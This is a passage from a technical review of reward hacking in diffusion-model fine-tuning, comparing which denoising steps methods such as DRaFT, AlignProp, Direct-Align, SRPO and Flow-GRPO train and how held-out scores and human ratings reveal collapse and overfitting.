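Training a model through only the last of 50 sampling steps also changes how it behaves at earlier steps. Clark and colleagues tested this by using the LoRA weights for only the last M steps, for values of M from 2 to 50. The images hardly changed when the weights were on for only the last few steps, and it took at least 10 to 20 steps to change them substantially.

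On its own, this result is not so surprising, because the image is nearly finished by the last two steps and no model could change it much. The reverse experiment, which used the LoRA weights for the first M steps and the original weights for the rest, is more informative. Applying the LoRA weights early in sampling turned out to be important too, although DRaFT-1 training had never computed a gradient there.

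The shared weights explain how this can happen. LoRA adds a small matrix product to a layer,

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

where $W_0$ holds the original weights and $BA$ is the part that training changes. The same $BA$ applies at step 1 and step 50. Whatever training teaches it about removing the last traces of noise also alters how the network turns static into a layout, and every later step then builds on the altered layout.

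Training on only the low-noise steps can also cause damage at other steps. Loss of variety is an example. If a model produces nearly the same picture from different noise, its images have converged in layout and content, which a single low-noise step can barely change. Yet the HPSv2 and PickScore models that Clark and colleagues trained with DRaFT-1 lost variety and photorealism. The update must have acted through steps that the gradient never reached.

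The switching experiments are limited evidence about hacking. Clark and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not score the mixed chains on HPSv2 or on a held-out reward. They also describe the images from longer stretches of LoRA as improved, so they were looking for where fine-tuning takes effect. Finding where it does damage would require repeating the experiment on a clearly hacked model.

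### Collapse, and attempts to prevent it

On the aesthetic reward, DRaFT reached high scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Images improved at first, but then the fine-tuned models collapsed to producing very similar high-scoring pictures. Clark and colleagues report this collapse for the methods they compared in general and do not link it to any value of K. In a milder failure, models trained on preference rewards sometimes produced detailed images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

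They tried two ways of restoring variety. The first was dropout, which randomly disables some of the reward network's units at each evaluation and so should make any fixed quirk harder to exploit. The model still collapsed, even with 95% of units disabled. This fits the proof by Jena and colleagues that maximizing any reward without a penalty eventually leaves only the top-scoring image. If the collapse had depended on fragile details of the aesthetic classifier, dropout should have helped more.

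The second attempt added a bonus for images that differ from one another. The bonus compared each image with only one other, because averaging over all pairs in a batch was too computationally demanding. It measured the difference either directly or with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. A large LPIPS bonus increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and made the images overly stylized.

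They had more success with overfitting to the reward. They trained on HPSv2 and checked the result on PickScore, using three remedies:

- shrinking the LoRA weights after training, which moves the model part of the way back towards the original;
- stopping training early;
- adding a KL penalty during training.

Of these remedies, shrinking the weights worked best. The KL penalty applied only to the last denoising step, the one step that DRaFT-LV trains. It limited the network's drift at that step but put no direct limit on the high-noise steps, where the switching experiments had shown large effects. A penalty on all the steps might have done better. All these trials used DRaFT-LV, with a stopping step of 1, so they don't show how hacking varies with K.

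### Random truncation in AlignProp

AlignProp, which Prabhudesai and colleagues introduced in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), treats the denoising chain as a recurrent network, since both apply the same weights repeatedly. It borrows a technique that researchers had used to handle long gradients in recurrent networks. For each update, it randomly chooses the step where backpropagation stops instead of fixing it. Prabhudesai and colleagues present this as their solution to collapse. They also note that backpropagation through modern text-to-image models can easily require several terabytes of memory.

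Later papers differ on which problem random truncation solves. *Text2Stereo* (2025), which uses AlignProp to train a generator of stereo image pairs, says that backpropagating through all the steps causes mode collapse and that random truncation avoids it. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives memory efficiency as the reason. Both effects are plausible, since a random stopping step halves the average length of the backward pass.

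In the survey's random truncation, K is uniform between 0 and T. A fixed K of 25 in a 50-step chain always trains the last 25 steps and never the first 25. A random K has the same average, but the last step nearly always receives a gradient, the middle step does about half the time, and the first step hardly ever does. No part of the chain goes untrained, but the low-noise steps still get far more training. Scaling up the terms for the rarely trained steps could correct the imbalance, but the survey's formula doesn't include this scaling.

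AlignProp attributes collapse to backpropagating through the whole chain, which is hard to reconcile with DRaFT. On that account, DRaFT-1, which uses the shortest possible gradient, should have kept its variety, but it did not. Random truncation may well delay collapse, perhaps by making the gradients less erratic, but that would not show that gradient length is the root cause. Shen and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, blaming concentration on the low-noise steps, which they designed Direct-Align to avoid.

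### Longer gradients in video

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) varies K, the number of final sampling steps that the gradient runs through, and evaluates the results with a score that training did not use. It fine-tunes Wan2.1, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion weights, using 25 sampling steps during training. The reward comes from Qwen2.5-VL, a frozen vision-language model that answers questions about whether the video matches the prompt, obeys basic physics and looks clean. The evaluation uses the overall score from VBench-2.0, which combines 18 measures and has 1,013 prompts. The original model scores 52.99.

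| K | Noise level where the gradient starts | VBench-2.0 | Peak memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 53.16 | 56 GB |
| 2 | 0.30 | 54.36 | 63 GB |
| 3 | 0.41 | 55.05 | 69 GB |
| 4 | 0.49 | 55.38 | 75 GB |

(The noise levels follow from the shift formula given earlier, with the shift of 5 that *Diffusion-DRF* lists, if the steps are evenly spaced before the shift.)

Three runs at K = 4 with different random seeds gave 55.38, 55.72 and 55.22, a standard deviation of 0.26. Given that variation, the K = 1 model is indistinguishable from the original, the rise from K = 1 to K = 3 is real, and the last rise of 0.33 is close to noise. Much of the improvement came in the benchmark's common-sense category, which rose from 52.93 to 56.96, while the human-fidelity category rose only from 79.49 to 80.51.

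The conflict with DRaFT, where shorter gradients did better, is smaller than it looks. The video runs stop at K = 4, which already uses 75 GB on an 80 GB graphics processor. DRaFT's reward also rose slightly between K = 1 and K = 5, and it fell off only above K = 10. In addition, because of the shift, the last 4 of 25 video steps cover almost half of the noise range, so the K = 4 model received gradients at noise levels where the shapes of objects may not yet have been fixed.

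VBench-2.0 is closer to a gold reward than HPSv2 was in the DRaFT table. But there are no proxy rewards for the four values of K, so the K = 4 model may have scored higher because it learned more from the same amount of training. The table shows that K = 1 is a poor choice for this model and reward, but not that it hacks more.

The same experiments offer better evidence that the choice of reward affects how soon training goes bad. One comparison run trained Wan2.1 on VideoAlign, a reward model built from human preferences about videos, and also backpropagated through only the last K steps. Its best checkpoint came at training step 500, after which the benchmark score gradually declined. With the question-based reward, the best checkpoint came at step 1,500, and training collapsed only after about 3,000 steps. VBench-2.0's separate variety score fell from 58.6 for the original model to 52.4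 with VideoAlign and rose to 64.4 with the question-based reward. Both runs truncated the gradient, so truncation can't explain why one went bad so much sooner, and the reward seems to be the cause. The VideoAlign result rests on a single run, though the gap in variety is large.

People also preferred the K = 4 model to the original when judging only how well the videos matched the prompt. Sixteen annotators compared 600 pairs of videos and chose the fine-tuned model's video 29.0% of the time and the original's 17.0%, with ties in the rest. So a truncated gradient can produce videos that people think match the prompt better, at least if training stops in time, but these votes would not reveal a loss of visual quality.

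### Hacking with a stop-gradient at step 25

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *DiT-Air*, describe a DRaFT-like run at a larger scale. The largest version of DiT-Air, Apple's text-to-image model, has a diffusion network of 2.8 billion weights. They trained all of these weights on HPSv2, using the 2,000 prompts on which the model had scored lowest. The sampling chain had 50 steps, with a stop-gradient at step 25.

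It is unclear which half of the chain they trained. They write that gradients flow only from step $T = 50$ down to step 25, with no updates before step 25. They use $z_T$ for the initial noise, so read literally, the gradient covers the high-noise half. But an ordinary stop-gradient blocks the path back towards the noise, which would leave only the low-noise half trained, as in DRaFT with K = 25. Their description fits this reading if $T$ here counts sampling steps up from the first. The low-noise half is more likely, since they say they follow DRaFT.

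Either way, the model hacked the reward. HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images, so Chen and colleagues stopped training early. The model they kept beat its predecessor on several metrics not used in training, with GenEval rising from 79.0 to 82.9, PickScore from 21.5 to 22.1 and the aesthetic score from 5.89 to 6.21. FID, a distance between the distributions of generated and real images, worsened from 22.5 to 32.2. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the distribution of images and consider FID unreliable after fine-tuning. A narrower range of images would also raise FID, so the increase could partly reflect lost variety.

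In DiT-Air, cutting off the gradient to half of the sampling chain didn't prevent reward hacking, so a stop-gradient is not a guaranteed safeguard. DiT-Air had no comparison run with a different stopping step, so it is unknown whether a different cut would have delayed the hacking.

### Small K at equal proxy gain

Testing whether a shorter gradient causes more hacking requires comparing models at equal proxy gain. The final DRaFT models don't allow this, because after the same 10,000 training steps the K = 1 model had gained more than twice as much HPSv2 as the K = 50 model. But every value of K took HPSv2 to at least 0.3033, so one could compare the checkpoint at which the K = 1 run passed that score with the final K = 50 model on PickScore, variety and human ratings. Clark and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

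DRaFT-1 trained on PickScore raised one held-out score, HPSv2, from 0.2695 to 0.2875, and DRaFT-LV raised it to 0.2870. So training through a single sampling step can improve a reward that wasn't used in training. Both rewards are built on CLIP, which makes this an easy test, yet Kim and Sim's DRaFT-LV run gave mixed results on PickScore.

Small K may do worse in a fair comparison. The gradient at the last step can change little except fine detail, so training favours whatever textures and colours the reward model scores highly, and because all steps share the same weights, the effect spreads through the chain. But gradients through many steps can spike and push the weights in directions that have little to do with the reward, which could also degrade the images. There is little direct evidence for either argument.

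## Does training only the low-noise steps cause more hacking?

The interval test described earlier is the natural way to answer this question, but DRaFT and ReFL are poorly suited to it because neither trains reliably at high noise. Shen and colleagues developed Direct-Align, which does train reliably there, and used it to fine-tune copies of FLUX.1-dev on three different noise ranges. Annotators found the most hacking in the copy trained only at low noise. This is the most direct test available, though its result is narrower than it first appears.

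### How Direct-Align trains at any noise level

Anyone who knows exactly which noise went into a noisy image can subtract it and get the clean image back. During training the noise is known, because the training program adds it. One round of Direct-Align goes like this:

1. Generate a finished image $x_0$ with the current model, without computing gradients.
2. Draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and mix it in to reach a chosen noise level, $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$.
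3. Run the network once on $x_t$ to get its noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta$. Use this prediction to remove only a small part of the noise, $\Delta\sigma$, and use the known $\epsilon$ to remove the rest.
4. Rescale the result to recover an image, score it with the reward model, and backpropagate through the single network run.

The recovered image is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_t - \Delta\sigma\,\epsilon_\theta - (\sigma_t - \Delta\sigma)\,\epsilon}{\alpha_t}$$

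Substituting the mixture from the second step shows what the reward model receives:

$$\hat{x} = x_0 + \frac{\Delta\sigma}{\alpha_t}\,(\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta)$$

This is the original image plus a small multiple of the network's error in predicting the noise. ReFL's one-step prediction is the same formula with $\Delta\sigma = \sigma_t$, so the network has to remove all the noise itself. Shen and colleagues show examples with $\Delta\sigma$ at 0.075 and 0.025, which at a noise level of 0.95 shrink the effect of the network's error to about 1/13 and 1/38 of its size in ReFL. The smaller value gave cleaner images. The method recovered the image's coarse structure even at 95% noise, and a quarter of the way through the chain the researchers could hardly tell the recovered image from the original.

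FLUX predicts a velocity instead of the noise, so the formula becomes $\hat{x} = x_0 + \Delta\sigma\,(v - v_\theta)$, where $v$ is the true velocity. As long as $\Delta\sigma$ stays fixed, the factor in front no longer depends on the noise level, and the reward's gradient would reach the network at the same strength at every step in the chain. This would make steps easier to compare than under truncated backpropagation and most other methods, which weight them very unequally.

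Shen and colleagues add noise to each image at several levels, score each recovered image and sum the gradients. They multiply each term by a discount $\lambda(t)$ that gives low-noise steps less weight, to limit hacking there. (The printed formula puts $\lambda(t)$ outside the sum, where it could not weight the levels differently, so it presumably belongs inside.) When comparing intervals, they switched the discount off because it would have weakened the training they wanted to test.

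### The three-interval experiment

Three copies of FLUX trained with PickScore as the reward. The first trained on the noisiest quarter of the noise levels, the second on the whole range, and the third on the cleanest quarter. FLUX mixes image and noise linearly, so the noisiest quarter covers images with at least 75% noise, and the cleanest covers images with at most 25%.

Shen and colleagues then drew 200 random prompts from the test set of HPD, the prompt collection that accompanies HPSv2. For each prompt, annotators compared the three copies' images for hacking artifacts, such as oversaturation, excessive smoothness or a lack of detail, and marked the worst image as hacked. A copy's hacking rate is the share of its images that they marked.

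The rates appear only in a bar chart, which shows a much higher hacking rate for the copy trained at low noise and a still considerable one for the copy trained on the whole range. Shen and colleagues think that low-noise training probably overfits to PickScore's bias towards smooth images, and that the whole-range copy hacked because its training included the low-noise steps.

If the whole-range copy drew its noise levels evenly, only about a quarter of its training fell in the cleanest quarter of the range. If their explanation is also right, a fairly small amount of low-noise training is enough to spoil the images. But this was also the only copy trained on the middle half of the range, which could have caused some of its hacking. A fourth copy trained on everything except the cleanest quarter would have settled this.

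### Weak points in the comparison

Annotators could mark only one image per prompt, so the three hacking rates depend on one another. They show which copy was worst most often, but are a poor measure of how often each copy hacked. If low-noise training made every image badly oversmoothed and whole-range training made every image almost as bad, the first copy would have a hacking rate of 100% and the second a rate of 0%. If all three copies were equally good and the annotators always picked one, each would get about a third of the marks, with a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points for 200 prompts. The comparison also left out the original FLUX, so it can't show whether the high-noise copy was better or worse than no fine-tuning.

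The wording of the annotators' question probably biased the result against low-noise training. They were asked about saturation, smoothness and missing detail, all faults that low-noise steps can produce. A copy trained at high noise is more likely to warp objects or repeat one composition, and an annotator who followed the instructions would have had little reason to mark either. In the notes to their code, Shen and colleagues describe problems at both ends of the chain and recommend training on the early-to-middle part. They warn that training too late "encourages color-based reward hacking" and that training too early, at noise levels above about 0.99, distorts structure.

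The choice of reward matters for the same reason. Shen and colleagues list known biases in common reward models: HPSv2 favours reddish images, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones. They also cite earlier findings that these models tend to overrate smooth images with little detail. All of these flaws concern colour, light and texture, which low-noise steps can still change. The experiment used only one reward, which has a known weakness in texture, and the damage appeared in the steps that control texture. A reward that overlooked missing backgrounds might well have produced the opposite ranking.

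Shen and colleagues don't report how much each copy's PickScore rose. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, gradients through the last few steps raised the reward more than twice as much as gradients through the whole chain. If the low-noise copy of FLUX also had the largest gain in PickScore, part of its extra hacking could come from more optimization.

### Training on all steps did not cure the hacking

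If the hacking came mainly from concentrating on low-noise steps, Direct-Align should largely avoid it in normal use, when it trains on the whole range of timesteps and discounts the low-noise end. Shen and colleagues tested this with HPSv2.1 as the reward, comparing Direct-Align with their own implementations of ReFL and DRaFT-LV. They scored the methods on 3,200 prompts. For 500 of these, five people per prompt, from a panel of ten trained annotators and three experts, graded the images on a four-level scale. The last two columns give the percentage of grades that were "excellent", the top level.

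| Model | Steps trained | HPSv2.1 (proxy) | PickScore | Realism, % | Aesthetics, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | – | 0.289 | 22.67 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| ReFL | Low-noise steps | 0.298 | 22.98 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| DRaFT-LV | The last step | 0.296 | 22.93 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Direct-Align | All, low-noise discounted | 0.294 | 23.03 | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| SRPO | All, with a relative reward | 0.289 | 23.04 | 38.9 | 40.5 |

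Direct-Align raised the proxy and the held-out PickScore, but its share of excellent grades for realism fell from 8.2% to 5.9%, which Shen and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. DRaFT-LV, which trains only the last step, kept the original's realism and gained slightly more HPSv2.1 than Direct-Align. If training at low noise caused more hacking, DRaFT-LV should have done worst. ReFL fits that explanation, with the lowest realism of the four, but ReFL and DRaFT-LV both train at low noise and ended up on opposite sides of Direct-Align.

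These differences are small. Treating each prompt as one independent observation gives a standard error of about 1.2 points on a rate of 8%, and the five grades per prompt reduce it somewhat. The drop to 5.9% is probably real. Direct-Align followed prompts better than the other two methods, with a GenEval score of 0.668 against 0.656 for ReFL and 0.636 for DRaFT-LV. The original model scored 0.678. Training at all noise levels may therefore have helped preserve prompt following, though not realism.

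SRPO, short for Semantic Relative Preference Optimization, is the only method in the table that people clearly preferred to the original. It keeps Direct-Align's way of reaching every noise level and changes the reward. Reward models such as HPSv2 turn the image and the text into two lists of numbers of equal length. They score how well the lists match by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Shen and colleagues add control words to the prompt, once for a quality they want (such as "realistic") and once for a quality they don't. The new reward is the difference between the two scores:

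$$r_{\text{SRP}}(x) = f_{\text{img}}(x)^{T}\,(C_1 - C_2)$$

Here $f_{\text{img}}(x)$ is the list of numbers that represents the image, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ represent the prompts with the wanted and unwanted words, respectively. Suppose an image scores 0.30 with the first prompt and 0.27 with the second, so its relative reward is 0.03. If making the image glossier adds 0.02 to both scores, the relative reward is still 0.03, so training doesn't favor gloss. A bias that raises one score more than the other would still change the relative reward.

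The jump from 5.9% to 38.9% is much larger than any difference between methods that train on different steps, but the main change between Direct-Align and SRPO was the reward. SRPO left the ordinary HPSv2.1 score unchanged at 0.289, so it optimized something else. Its control words were about realism and texture, and the annotators graded realism and detail. A reward closer to what the annotators graded explains the result at least as well as reduced hacking does.

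SRPO can apply the reward and the penalty at different noise levels by computing the penalty in the reverse direction of the chain, from image towards noise. Shen and colleagues introduced this because they had found that hacking occurs mainly at the low-noise steps. When they computed both terms at the same step instead, realism and texture were only slightly worse. They also suggest that developers switch off the penalty branch to check for reward hacking, because finding it "likely indicates correct implementation". So they expect Direct-Align to hack without the penalty.

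Two ablations support a role for the low-noise steps. When Shen and colleagues removed the discount $\lambda(t)$, the images became oversaturated, with unnatural textures. When they removed the high-noise training, realism fell and saturation and artifacts increased, but this change also made the scoring resemble ReFL's one-step prediction. Removing the discount is the cleaner test because it only shifts weight towards low noise. Putting less weight on the low-noise steps evidently reduces the hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

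### Low-noise and whole-chain training at equal proxy gain

Two other papers contain the matched comparison that the three-interval experiment lacks. Both ran ReFL, which trains only on low-noise steps, and DRTune, which computes gradients at steps spread along the whole chain and avoids long gradient products by blocking the gradient at the input of each step. Kim and Sim compared the two methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3, and *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared them on FLUX.1-dev. Every run used HPSv2 or its update HPSv2.1 as the training reward, and the table gives the proxy as HPSv2.1 multiplied by 100.

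| Base model | Training | HPSv2.1 (proxy) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| | ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| | DRTune | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.842 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| | ReFL | 31.22 | 22.37 | 1.151 |
| | DRTune | 31.31 | 22.33 | 1.162 |
| FLUX.1-dev | None | 30.78 | 22.79 | 1.046 |
| | ReFL | 38.52 | 23.63 | 1.347 |
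| | DRTune | 38.82 | 23.52 | 1.356 |

On all three base models, ReFL and DRTune ended within 0.3 points of each other on the proxy. ReFL scored slightly higher on PickScore each time, and DRTune slightly higher on ImageReward. There is no sign that low-noise training lost more quality for the same proxy gain. The largest proxy gains were on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where both held-out scores also rose substantially for both methods.

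However, held-out reward models can miss the fault that Shen and colleagues' annotators were looking for. If PickScore and ImageReward also overrate smooth images, both scores could rise while a model's images became steadily smoother. In Direct-Align's own results, PickScore rose while realism fell. The comparison also resembles the one between the low-noise and whole-range copies in the three-interval experiment, which both hacked considerably, and it includes no model trained only at high noise.

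The table's FLUX results are also hard to compare across papers. ReFL raised HPSv2.1 by 7.7 points in Liang and colleagues' run, by 0.9 in Shen and colleagues' and by 0.4 in Kim and Sim's own FLUX run. Different prompts and settings account for some of the spread, but the amount of optimization clearly varies a great deal between runs of the same method. A claim that ReFL does or doesn't hack FLUX therefore means little without the proxy gain.

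Liang and colleagues give a different reason for training at high noise, which is that it is needed to change an image's layout. Their method, LeapAlign, generates an image with the full chain and picks two random points along it. It then sends the gradient back through only two long jumps, one from the first point to the second and one from there to the finished image. Because the points are random, training can reach any noise level, and memory use stays constant. Restricting the points to the cleaner half of the noise range lowered the GenEval score. Images from ReFL and DRaFT-LV kept much the same layout as the original model's.

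LeapAlign also did better on the position category of GenEval, which checks whether objects are where the prompt puts them. The original model got 19.5% right, DRaFT-LV 24.0%, ReFL 26.75% and LeapAlign 30.25%. The two low-noise methods, DRaFT-LV and ReFL, improved on the original model too, presumably because a change to shared weights acts at every step. High-noise training is a better way to fix composition, but these results don't show whether low-noise training causes more hacking. Liang and colleagues did not measure hacking, and the held-out scores all went up.

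Papers nonetheless commonly assume that training only the low-noise steps increases reward hacking. *Flash-DMD* states that applying reward models in the final denoising stage leads to reward hacking. It instead uses a reward model built on a diffusion network, which can score a noisy latent at any step, so training is not limited to the final stage.

### Steep rewards and small changes

Low-noise steps can alter an image only slightly, so the damage they can do depends on how much the reward changes in response to small changes in the image. A small change $\delta$ to an image $x$ changes the reward $r$ by about $\nabla r(x) \cdot \delta$. The best change of size at most $\rho$ therefore raises the reward by about $\rho\,\lVert \nabla r(x) \rVert$, where $\lVert \nabla r(x) \rVert$ is the steepness of the reward. Where the reward is flat, the model has to improve the picture visibly to score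 higher, but where it is steep, an invisible adjustment can raise the reward as much as a better composition.

Kim and Sim turned steepness into a measurement, the average drop in reward when each image moves a short distance in the worst direction:

$$S_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, r(x) - \min_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert < \rho} r(x + \epsilon) \Big]$$

They approximate the minimum with a single step against the reward's gradient, which makes $S_1$ roughly $\rho\,\lVert \nabla r(x) \rVert$. This is the steepness measure that correlated with lower held-out scores, as reported earlier. In that experiment, Kim and Sim trained the model with DRaFT-K, which in their implementation covers only the last sampling step, and they did no comparable run at high noise. The measurements therefore fit the idea that low-noise training finds steep spots in the reward, but they can't show that high-noise training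 avoids them.

Low-noise training plausibly makes some hacks easier, because the network can see more of the image. To exploit a steep spot, the network has to add a fine pattern that suits the particular image. At a noise level of 0.1 the input is 90% image, so the network can fit the pattern to the existing texture. At 0.95 the input is only 5% image and noise hides the texture, so the network has nothing to fit the pattern to. An overall colour cast doesn't have to be fitted to each image, since the same purple tint raises PickScore on most of them. High-noise training could probably learn to add one too.

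Kim and Sim's remedy, RSA-FT (reward sharpness-aware fine-tuning), leaves the choice of steps alone and works on the steepness. Before computing each update, it shifts the generated image a little in the direction that lowers the reward fastest:

$$\delta = -\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{x_0} r}{\lVert \nabla_{x_0} r \rVert}$$

It shifts the model's weights in the same way, then uses the gradient at this worse nearby point. An image on a narrow spike of the reward scores poorly once shifted, so training is no longer drawn to the spike. An image on a broad plateau is hardly affected. The best shift size was $\rho = 0.01$. If the formula applies to the pixels of a 512 × 512 colour image, this shift is spread over 786,432 numbers and changes each by about 0.00001, while one brightness level on an ordinary screen is about 0.004.

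RSA-FT had its largest effect on AlignProp, which truncates backpropagation at a random step. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, plain AlignProp raised the proxy, HPSv2.1, from 23.57 to 24.93 and lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, which looks like mild hacking. With RSA-FT, HPSv2.1 reached 32.02 and PickScore 21.53. A method that only blocked hacking would probably not raise the proxy above plain AlignProp's score, but RSA-FT raised it by 7 points. RSA-FT may have made the gradients steadier and the training more effective in general. Kim and Sim did not compare the runs at equal proxy gain, so it is hard to separate this effect from a reduction in hacking.

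Their results also allow a rough check on whether steep rewards are mainly a low-noise problem. If they are, RSA-FT should help ReFL more than DRTune. On PickScore, RSA-FT added 0.17 to ReFL and 0.01 to DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 0.42 and 0.16 on SDXL. But on Stable Diffusion 3 it added 0.04 and 0.08, and on FLUX 0.07 and 0.08. The ImageReward gains on the three larger models were all bigger for DRTune. (On Stable Diffusion 1.5 the paper gives two values for DRTune with RSA-FT, 1.452 and 0.903. The text agrees with the second, so the first is probably a slip.)

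Kim and Sim also used FID to measure how far the images had drifted from the original model's. RSA-FT cut ReFL's drift from 76.4 to 48.7 but slightly increased DRTune's, from 88.8 to 92.9. We would expect this pattern if steep spots mattered most at low noise, but it comes from only two methods, and the held-out scores don't consistently show it.

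## Why do policy-gradient methods update some steps harder than others?

Reward backpropagation favours the low-noise steps because developers usually cut the gradient off before it reaches the rest of the chain. Policy-gradient methods, in their standard form, compute an update for every denoising step and give every step the same reward, the score of the finished image. *Explore or Converge?* attributes reward hacking to this shared reward. The updates still differ in size by a factor of about 20 from one end of the chain to the other because of the randomness that these methods add to sampling.

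### Random steps and clipped updates

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO appeared in May 2025 and extended GRPO from language models to image generators. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), Flow-GRPO raised accuracy from 63% to 95% on GenEval and from 59% to 92% on text rendering. The survey describes the growth of research around Flow-GRPO since then as explosive.

A flow model normally samples deterministically, so the same starting noise always gives the same image. Policy-gradient training has to compare choices that could have gone differently, so both methods add fresh noise at every step. For a step of length $\Delta t$, the sampler is

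$$x_{t-\Delta t} = \underbrace{x_t - \Delta t\Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat{x}_1\Big]}_{\mu_\theta} + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$ is the network's guess of the pure noise in the image. With $\sigma_t = 0$ this is the ordinary deterministic step. Otherwise, the extra term removes a little more of the predicted noise and the last term puts the same amount of fresh noise back. (Here $\sigma_t$ is the strength of the added randomness, not the noise weight in the mixing formula.) The part marked $\mu_\theta$ is the mean of the step, the only part that depends on the weights.

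Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_t = \eta\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, so its steps are much more random at high noise than at low noise. DanceGRPO uses a constant $\sigma_t$, 0.3 by default. In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that smaller values weakened training considerably and that larger ones sometimes made the fine-tuned model produce noisy images.

Improvements learned with noisy sampling, and presumably reward hacking too, mostly carry over to the deterministic sampling that people usually return to after training. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, by Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, measured the difference in reward between the two ways of sampling and found that it narrowed as training went on.

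DanceGRPO generates 12 images for each prompt, all from the same starting noise, so they differ only because of the noise added along the chain. In video generation, giving each sample its own starting noise always led to reward hacking and unstable training, Xue and colleagues report. Each image then gets its advantage $A$, and the objective averages the following quantity over images and steps:

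$$\min\big(r_t A,\; \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\kappa,\, 1+\kappa)\,A\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the importance ratio at step $t$, which the clip function limits to the range $1 \pm \kappa$. Both methods use $\kappa = 0.0001$. For an above-average image, training pushes the ratio up, and the gradient becomes zero once the ratio passes 1.0001. For a below-average image, training pushes the ratio down, and the gradient becomes zero below 0.9999. Clipping is meant to stop the model from changing too much based on one batch of images. At the start of a batch every ratio is exactly 1, because the model hasn't changed since it generated the samples, so clipping can take effect only from the second update on. DanceGRPO makes four updates per batch.

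Clipping did not prevent hacking when Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPSv2.1 alone, without a KL penalty. They omit the penalty by default because they saw little difference in performance without it. HPSv2.1 rose from 0.304 to 0.372 while GenEval fell from 0.659 to 0.561, and the images took on an unnatural "oily" look. Adding CLIP score as a second reward gave a smaller HPSv2.1 gain (to 0.343) and raised GenEval to 0.687. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, training on HPSv2.1 alone raised GenEval from 0.421 to 0.521, so the same reward and algorithm can lead to hacking on one model, as measured by a held-out score, and not on another.

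### Why the ratio drifts below 1

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, argue that clipping fails for a reason one can derive from the sampler. Let $\mu_{\text{old}}$ be the mean of a step under the model that drew the sample, and let $\Delta\mu = \mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_\theta$ be how far training has since moved it. The sampled step was $\mu_{\text{old}} + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\epsilon$. Both models assign it a Gaussian probability with the same spread, so the log of the importance ratio is a difference of two squared distances:

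$$\log r_t = -\frac{\lVert \Delta\mu + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\epsilon \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2 \Delta t} + \frac{\lVert \epsilon \rVert^2}{2}$$

Expanding the square cancels the $\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2$ terms and leaves

$$\log r_t = -\frac{\lVert \Delta\mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2 \Delta t} - \frac{\Delta\mu \cdot \epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

The last term averages to zero over the random noise, so

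$$\mathbb{E}[\log r_t] = -\frac{\lVert \Delta\mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2 \Delta t}$$

This is zero if the mean has not moved and negative otherwise. The samples cluster around the old mean, so moving the mean in any direction makes a typical sample less probable.

The drift moves the ratios of below-average images towards the lower bound, where clipping removes them from the update. It moves the ratios of above-average images away from the upper bound, the only one that could stop their updates. Training therefore keeps pushing towards high-scoring images without clipping to limit it, which is dangerous when the proxy overrates some of them.

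It seems doubtful that the drift separates diffusion models, which take Gaussian steps, from language models, which choose among discrete tokens, as Wang and colleagues claim. For any two distributions, the expected log ratio under the old one equals minus the KL divergence from the old to the new, so it is never positive for tokens either. A true importance ratio also averages exactly 1, because a few large values balance many that are slightly below 1. Wang and colleagues observed an average ratio below 1, which must have an additional cause.

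That ingredient is probably an average over the latent. A 512-pixel image in Stable Diffusion 3.5 has a latent of 65,536 numbers. If each number's mean moved by 2% of the added noise's standard deviation, the formula above would give an expected log ratio of about −13, yet Wang and colleagues put typical ratios within 0.001 of 1. Dividing the log probability by 65,536 would explain such small values, and verl-omni's *GRPO-Guard* (2026), an implementation in a training library, does average the squared shift this way. With averaging, the drift is $-\delta^2/2$, where $\delta$ is the typical shift per number relative to the noise, and the random spread is only $\delta/\sqrt{65{,}536}$, or $\delta/256$, so the drift can easily outweigh the spread.

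A worked case shows the effect at the two ends of the chain. Suppose a few updates change the network's velocity by the same amount at $t = 0.9$ and $t = 0.1$, and the two steps have equal length. Under Flow-GRPO's formula the added noise is nine times weaker at $t = 0.1$, so the relative shift $\delta$ is nine times larger there. Taking $\delta = 0.02$ at low noise gives these figures:

| | High noise ($t = 0.9$) | Low noise ($t = 0.1$) |
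|---|---|---|
| Relative shift $\delta$ | 0.0022 | 0.02 |
| Average log ratio, in multiples of the clip range | −0.025 | −2.0 |
| Spread of the log ratio, in multiples of the clip range | 0.087 | 0.78 |
| Samples below the lower bound | None | About 90% |
| Samples above the upper bound | None | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

The clipping counts in Flow-GRPO show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues recorded how often the ratio left the allowed range at each denoising step during training. It often fell below the lower bound at the last step they counted, but never at any other step, and it never rose above the upper bound.

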